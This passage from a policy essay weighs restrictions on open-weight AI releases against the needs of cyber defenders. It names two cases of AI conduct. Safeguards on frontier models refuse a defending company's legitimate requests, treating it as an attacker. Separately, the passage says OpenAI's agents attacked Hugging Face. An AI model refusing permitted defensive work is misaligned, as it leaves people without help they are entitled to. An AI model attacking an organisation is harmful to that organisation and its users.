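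A narrow rule could meet most of this objection. Models already published would stay available, and a test-based rule would let developers publish any new model that passed. A company that wants cheap help with coding doesn't need a model that can design a pathogen. Hacking is harder to address, because a rule strict enough to stop the next GLM-5.3 might also stop the best open-weight coding models. Dangerous biology is easier to filter out of a useful model, so a release rule limited to biology would burden other countries less.

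Pausing open-weight releases would also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards stopped American frontier models from helping. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks defences that stop one attack can then stop millions. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI told TechCrunch that this is overstated, because ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week and hospitals cannot adapt that fast.

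Defenders could instead use closed models through programmes like Project Glasswing, which gives them stronger tools than any they could download. But Glasswing began with only about 50 organisations, and Hugging Face needed help in the middle of an attack. A release pause would be easier to justify if closed developers first set up a way for an ordinary company under attack to get a capable model within hours, without safeguards that block its requests as if they came from an attacker.
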